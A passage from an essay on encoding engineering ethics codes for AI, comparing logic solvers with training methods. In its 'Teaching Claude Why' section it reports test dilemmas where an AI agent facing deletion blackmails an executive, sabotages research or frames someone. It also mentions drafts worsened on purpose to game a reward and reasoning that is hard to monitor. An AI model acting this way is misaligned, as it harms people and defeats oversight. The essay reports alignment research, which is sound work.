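Tools for search and calculation may provide some of the same benefit as a solver. In *DAR*, a follow-up study, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a file and gave models tools to search it and run calculations, instead of placing everything in the prompt. On the hard questions about tax owed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34% to 11%, and some of the weaker models used about four times as much text as the stronger ones. The researchers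 had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it could do in either setup.

### Questions without a calculation

Engineer A's case involves no arithmetic, so the tax questions that require no calculation, such as whether one person counts as another's dependant, are a better guide to it. On these questions, all 12 models that Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested did better answering directly than using Prolog. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% directly and 80% with Prolog, and GPT-5 scored 90% and 81%. Rewording the cases made little difference to either method.

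The Prolog method used the expert rules here too, and with those rules and facts translated by hand, the solver gets every question right. The models must therefore have lost those points while turning the cases into facts. They evidently understood many of the cases well enough to answer a question about them but not well enough to describe them in the required vocabulary.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver helps when a problem has many possible solutions to search through and states nearly all the information needed to solve it. Their clearest example is the zebra puzzle, which gives clues such as "Peter is directly left of the person who loves the spaghetti eater" and asks who lives in which house. With six houses and six features, each feature can be arranged in 720 ways, which gives 720⁶, or more than 100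 quadrillion, possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28% of the puzzles by reasoning in words. It solved 72% when it instead wrote a program for a solver, with one example to follow.

The result was the reverse for questions about whether a scientific conclusion follows from some everyday facts. GPT-4o scored 82% when answering in words and only 27% with Prolog, although it had no example to follow in that test. Such arguments rely on unstated common knowledge, and a solver can use only what the program contains. Newer models write much better programs than GPT-4o, but the difference between the two kinds of problem doesn't depend on one model's skill at programming.

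By this standard, a single conflict of duties is a poor candidate for a solver. The facts of Engineer A's case match only one of the 1,024 possible combinations, so there is nothing to search. The board's account also leaves out facts that readers already know, such as that people who live in a building are close to its wiring, or that a building sold "as is" will still have its defects after the sale. A program would need these stated explicitly, and a model could easily omit one. He and Wang also found that models struggle to formalise statements about what is necessary or possible. The logic of what people must and may do is closely related and can be just as easy to get wrong.

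### Leaving the vague words in English

Some of these problems arise because Prolog needs everything in symbols. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) presents Logitext, a system that translates only part of a document. A person marks the clauses in a policy and the logical connections between them. The clauses stay in English, and a language model judges whether each one is true. A solver then combines the judgments.

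One of their examples is a content moderation policy. It counts a message as disruptive if three conditions hold:

- The message is addressed at a group (C1).
- Ethnicity, gender, nationality or a similar characteristic defines the group (C2).
- The message involves bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocide (C5).

In symbols, the message is disruptive if C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (C3 ∨ C4 ∨ C5), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". "Americans love ice cream" is about a group defined by nationality, so C1 and C2 are true. But it involves no bias, violence or genocide, so the part in parentheses is false and the message can stay. Nobody has to define bias in logic, because the model decides whether a message contains it.

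Oh and colleagues use this arrangement to measure what they call the compositional gap. They ask a model whether each clause is true of a message, and separately whether the message breaks the policy as a whole. A solver combines the model's answers about the clauses. The gap is the difference between the accuracy of the solver's verdicts and the accuracy of the model's own. If the solver's verdicts are right for nine messages out of ten and the model's are right for seven, the gap is 20 percentage points. Because the same model judges the clauses, the gap isolates its difficulty in putting the answers together. (The compositionality gap that Press and colleagues documented is different, since it concerns linked questions of fact and involves no solver.)

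The gap was large for small models and for policies with many clauses, but it shrank for stronger models. That counts against the idea that language models are inherently unable to combine conditions. It also suggests that a solver will add less to a model's verdict on a single case as models improve, at least for policies of this size.

Listing every combination that breaks a policy is much harder. In the version above, C1 and C2 must both be true, along with at least one of C3, C4 and C5, so 7 of the 32 possible combinations are valid. The full policy treats seven group characteristics and five kinds of content as separate clauses. A disruptive message needs at least one of each, so (2⁷ − 1) × (2⁵ − 1), or 3,937, combinations are valid. Across the policies the researchers tested, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations the solver found.

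A logic solver could list every combination of facts in which two of an engineer's duties apply and neither has priority. Few engineers will need such a list, but a profession that is revising its code might use it to decide what engineers should do in each case. A language model with access to a programming tool could presumably write a short program to produce the list, but it would then be using a kind of solver.

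In tests with GPT-4o, Logitext gave better verdicts than ordinary prompting with examples on seven of ten legal and general language tasks. It was 83% accurate in judging whether a US federal court could hear a case, compared with 76% for ordinary prompting. But on a task about companies' disclosures of how they certify their supply chains, it scored 33% and ordinary prompting scored 72%. The researchers had only 12 messages for each moderation policy.

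Errors had two main causes. Sometimes the model got a clause wrong even though it reached the right verdict on the document as a whole. Other times, the person marking up the document had misread its logic, for example by treating a list of examples as a list of requirements. NSPE's board considered the facts of the bridge case "in their totality", and a model that does the same may sometimes detect that an answer about one clause doesn't fit the rest of the case.

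How much an error about one clause matters depends on the formula. In the moderation policy, a wrong answer about bias makes no difference if the message also threatens violence, since either is enough. Engineer A's duty to notify the authorities requires three conditions together, so when all three hold, a single wrong judgment changes the verdict. If a model judges each condition correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the solver reaches the right verdict in those cases 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. A model that answered the whole question directly and was right 90% of the time would do better. To match it, the solver would need each judgment to be right about 96.5% of the time.

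The errors would also be lopsided. If a contractor has repaired the wiring but the other two conditions hold, the solver wrongly requires a report only when the model misses the repair and gets the other two conditions right. That happens 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%, of the time, whereas the system would overlook a real duty to report 14% of the time. A profession that puts public safety first would probably prefer the opposite imbalance, and could ask for human review whenever two of the three conditions clearly hold.

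### What a solver could do for Engineer A

A logic solver is better suited to combining rules than to applying or weighing them, because once somebody has settled the facts, the user's phrasing can't change the verdict. A leading model can probably combine two rules and a ranking without a solver. A solver should become more useful as a professional code gains clauses, exceptions and cross-references, or when the profession has recently changed the code.

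A solver can identify which judgments affect the verdict, although it can't make those judgments itself, such as whether the client had "overruled" Engineer A. Suppose an engineer is unsure about three facts in the bridge case: whether the agency expected confidentiality, whether the inspector was competent to assess the wall, and whether the suspected defect counted as an established danger. The solver can try all eight combinations of answers. If the verdict changes only with the answer about the defect, the engineer knows to take that question to a colleague. The board did something similar when it identified one of four differences from 89-7 as decisive.

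Separating the verdict from the drafting might also help when a model has the relevant fact but leaves it out. In the withdrawn-drug case, a solver with a rule against recommending withdrawn drugs could have blocked the recommendation if it had received the model's note of the drug's status. This would work only if the model still recorded the status accurately under pressure, which none of the solver studies tested.

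A solver mostly can't weigh one duty against another, because somebody has to supply the weights or the ranking. For example, NSPE's code doesn't rank one duty above the other when breaking a confidence would serve the public interest but nobody's safety is at stake. The most a solver can do in that case is show that the rules don't settle the conflict.

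## Can the weighing of duties be trained into the model instead?

Engineers learn to handle conflicts like Engineer A's without a logic solver. They read their code of ethics, discuss cases and learn from colleagues who correct them. Many AI researchers hope to teach language models in a similar way. If training can teach a model to apply principles written in ordinary English, nobody has to put the structure of professional duties in a separate program.

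### Principles in prose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't require developers to state what a model should value. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI. It starts from a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, and feedback from a model replaces much of the feedback from people.

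In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out two limits of that method. Developers fix the principles before training, so adapting the model to new ones can mean expensive retraining. The method also uses one randomly chosen principle at a time, so a model trained on confidentiality in one example and public safety in the next gets little training in deciding between them.

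Some later methods train a model to reason about its principles as it answers, but the list of principles is still fixed. Others leave the model unchanged and put the principles in the prompt, sometimes with instructions to criticise and revise a first draft. A profession could then update the code the model follows by editing the prompt. However, these prompting methods depend on how well the model already reasons about principles, and in TenetBench two models broke professional codes more often with reasoning switched on.

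### Learning to follow unfamiliar principles

Bell and colleagues tried to train models to follow whatever principles they were given. They collected 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, such as admitting flaws and respecting privacy. Each training prompt came with a random selection of them, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one list.

Training had two phases. In the first, the model drafted an answer, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1, decided whether the draft needed revision. If it did, GPT-4.1 wrote a critique and a new version. The model under training then learned to imitate the whole sequence.

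The second phase used reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a judge model compared each first draft with the untrained model's answer and each revision with its own first draft. Before weighting, a win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss as low as −1, with a bonus of 2 for winning both comparisons. The bonus discourages the model from writing a bad draft on purpose so that its revision looks better. Doing that would score −1 for the draft and 1 for the revision, a total of 0, while improving on a good draft would score 4.

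The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles they hadn't seen, some of which came from professional codes. The table gives the range of win rates across models, with a tie counted as half a win. The law results cover only four models.

| Principles in the test | Against principles in the prompt | Against prompted critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
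| 16 general principles | 82.5–94.7% | 66.8–86.9% |
| 9 medical principles | 63.0–90.5% | 59.9–86.3% |
| 22 financial principles | 51.5–82.4% | 57.2–80.2% |
| 53 rules for lawyers | 47.3–73.9% | 47.3–75.9% |

The medical results are encouraging because the training contained no medical code. But a win means only that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated one answer as fitting the principles better than another, and both answers could still break them. Compared with putting the principles in the prompt, the new method reduced clear violations of the general principles for all five models. In medicine, the reduction was statistically significant only for the Tulu and Mistral models. The 162 people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions were online workers, so the study doesn't establish that doctors would approve of the answers.

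Three of the four models did no better when trained on the full list of rules for lawyers than when given the rules in the prompt. The length of the list does not seem to explain this. The first phase of training used at most 15 principles at a time, but when the researchers cut the list to 12 rules, the win rate fell for three of the four models, in one case to 16%. The judge's errors may explain the poor results, because human reviewers preferred the new method's answers much more often than the judge did on a sample of these legal comparisons. Bell and colleagues kept law out of their main results for this reason.

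The lawyers' list also has a problem that better training wouldn't fix. It says that a lawyer "shall not reveal information relating to client representation without informed consent", but leaves out the exceptions, including the one for preventing death or serious injury. A model that followed this principle perfectly would misstate the lawyer's duty when confidentiality conflicts with safety.

A principle written in prose also gives little guidance on what to do when it conflicts with another. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit way to give one principle priority. A user could add the sentence "Safety prevails over confidentiality", and the medical list calls responsibility to the patient "paramount", but the researchers didn't test separately whether such wording settled conflicts. During training, they told the judge to consider the principles as a whole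 and to avoid clear violations of "an important principle", but the judge had to decide which principles were important. A model trained this way may therefore learn to weigh duties as the judge does rather than as the profession does.

### Practising the parts or the whole

A developer teaching a model an engineering code might start with one clause at a time, because short exercises are easier to write and mark. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that has learned separate skills can combine them.

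They represent each task as a dependency graph. Each point is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one point to another means the second needs the result of the first. The simplest graphs are chains that repeat a single skill. Harder chains switch between skills. In the hardest graphs, the work splits into branches whose results the model must later combine. Engineer A's case is a small example of this last shape. One branch settles whether the duty of confidentiality applies, another whether the duty to notify the authorities applies, and the ranking combines the two results.

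The experiments used operations on data structures, whose results a computer can check exactly. In a single-skill exercise, the model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from 0, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. He and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. They rewarded only correct final answers.

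Training on composed tasks improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations often improved those but didn't reliably help with composed tasks. The difference was largest for the branching tasks. All the models performed the individual operations in these tasks almost perfectly, but the performance of the model trained on separate operations soon fell to nearly zero as the whole tasks got longer. More practice on single operations could hardly have helped, since the model had already mastered them.

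A simple example shows how high marks on exercises can hide this problem. Suppose 1% of the exercises ask which of two applicable duties prevails, and a model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. It scores 99% on the exercises but fails every case in which the duties conflict. He and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

probability of failing a whole task ≤ *C* × error rate on the exercises

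Here *C* is how many times more often the worst-covered type of step occurs in whole tasks than in the exercises. In the example, the step occurs once in every case of conflict but makes up only one exercise in 100, so *C* is 100. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is safer to infer success on a step from success on whole tasks. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get that step right.

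Composed training had limits too. The model trained on problems of length 5 to 10, and its accuracy on the branching tasks dropped sharply as the length increased towards 30. It improved only modestly on tasks that required a skill it hadn't practised. The first limit may not matter for Engineer A, whose problem is much shorter, with only a few clauses about safety and confidentiality. The second could matter when a profession adds a new kind of duty. Composed training showed the same advantage on several-step chains when He and colleagues tested two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in a small test with requests that needed several software tools. None of these tasks involved a vague clause or a disputed fact.

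Training on whole cases can still teach a model a shortcut if the shortcut fits most of them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training procedure to address this. In one of their invented datasets, a company complies with a regulation if its margin is high and its debt is low, but 70% of the training examples follow a cruder rule about revenue. Their program compares the change each example would make to the model's weights with the change that would improve answers on a separate set of cases where only the true rule works. It reduces the influence of examples whose changes point in a different direction, or that mainly teach the final answer instead of the reasoning.

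Cao and colleagues report better robustness, but with a model of only 3.2 million parameters. Their method also needs someone to supply the separate set. For a professional code, that set would consist of cases that people already agree on and that a shortcut can't solve, such as the near-identical pairs in which only one client has repaired the wiring.

### Teaching the reasons

Larger models may learn principles more generally. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company is about to wipe an AI agent, and the agent learns from emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test is whether the agent blackmails him. In two others, the agent can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

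The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved across the three tests.

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
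| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, a user faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only advised the user in conversation, whereas in the tests it acted by itself with software tools. Training on this advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

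Anthropic saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A professional body that trained a model on its own test cases could likewise mistake good test results for good behavior in other situations.

It is less clear whether the advice format itself made the difference. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, close to the rate without extra training. The answers to the similar dilemmas in the table had not gone through the same rewriting, so the difference could come from the kind of dilemma, the quality of the answers, or both. The results still support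 teaching reasons, because among the similar dilemmas, training on answers with more ethical reasoning worked much better than training on answers that only showed good behaviour.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

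Blackmail is an easier ethical question than Engineer A's because no professional code permits it. The agent has to resist a temptation, not decide between two real duties. The experiments are more relevant to models that know the right answer and don't act on it, like those in *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* that gave sound professional advice but drafted harmful documents. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on advice can change actions. But those models already gave good advice, so advising well evidently doesn't always lead a model to act well.

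Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, presumably including Claude Sonnet 5, which did best in TenetBench. Sonnet 5's result is only weak evidence that the training helps with professional duties, because the models in TenetBench differ in many other ways.

A more recent assessment from the same company is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and part of its work is to investigate why they misbehave.

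The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some doesn't, in a limited set of tests on older models. They also saw a narrow effect of Claude's earlier training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The AI's name, like the age of Engineer A's building, should make no difference. Lindsey's statement is a broad judgment, not a measurement of professional ethics, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on engineers' dilemmas will also handle accountants' dilemmas.

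### A code in the weights, the prompt or a solver

These methods put a profession's code in different places. Kutasov and colleagues train principles into the model's weights, while Bell and colleagues train a general skill and leave the principles in the prompt. The solver-based systems keep the rules in a separate program. The choice affects what a review board could check, which considerations the system could detect, and how much work it would take to update the system when the profession's code changes.

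A solver can list the rules and facts that produced its verdict. If the verdict is that Engineer A should notify the authorities, the board can see that it relied on the client's refusal to make repairs and on the priority of safety. Bell and colleagues' models leave a record in English, with a first draft, an assessment, a critique and a revision. Engineers could read this more easily than Prolog, and it may contain considerations that no formal rule covers. However, the record may not describe what caused the answer. Bell and colleagues concede that training may have rewarded final answers that don't follow from the reasoning before them.

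That worry is growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but a board of seven engineers could hardly do this without help.

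The solver's record shows exactly how the facts lead to the verdict, but if a language model supplied the facts, the record doesn't explain why the model classified the client as having refused. To check that classification, a board would have to read the case or change its details and see whether the model's answer changed.

Training has a clearer advantage with considerations that nobody wrote down. In the bridge case, the public agency already knew about the suspected defect, which a sensible adviser would take into account even if no clause mentioned it. A model can use such a fact from an ordinary description, while a solver can use it only if somebody has written a rule about it. But whoever writes the training material influences how much the fact counts. Anthropic's constitution sets out Anthropic's view of how Claude should behave, and an engineering society might disagree with what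 a model infers from it about an engineer's duties.

The costs are harder to compare. Bell and colleagues' models used an average of about 2,150 prompt and output tokens per question. Putting the principles in the prompt used about 960, and prompting for a critique and revision used about 3,490. But the trained models wrote more than the prompted ones, and output usually costs more than input, so the saving over critique and revision may disappear in practice. Running a solver on a few rules takes almost no compute. Most of the work is in formalising the code and having a language model translate each case, and for questions without calculations, the translation reduced accuracy by more than the solver improved it.

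Training also requires access to the model. A profession could train an open-weight model on its code of conduct, but with many commercial models, users may be able to change only the prompt.

When a professional code changes, a programmer can edit the solver's rules, and a user can edit a prompt just as quickly. Principles in the weights are much harder to replace. If NSPE added an exception to its confidentiality clause, a model that had learned the old clause might need retraining, then testing to check that nothing else had changed. Bell and colleagues' approach avoids most of this work, although a model could still apply an old clause it learned in pre-training. Easy updating is therefore a reason to keep the code outside the weights, but not necessarily to put it in a solver.

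A profession could also combine these approaches. A developer could turn some of the 1,024 combinations of facts from case 89-7 into written cases, reward a model for reaching the solver's verdict on them, and test it on the rest. This would give the model practice on whole cases, as He and colleagues recommend, and use the profession's ranking instead of a judge model's. The trained model could give advice in ordinary English while the solver checked its verdict, and a person could review any case where the two disagreed.

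When a profession's code doesn't rank two duties, the developer would need members of the profession to give their reasons as well as their verdicts, including where they disagree. Otherwise, training would push the model towards a single answer on questions the profession has left open.
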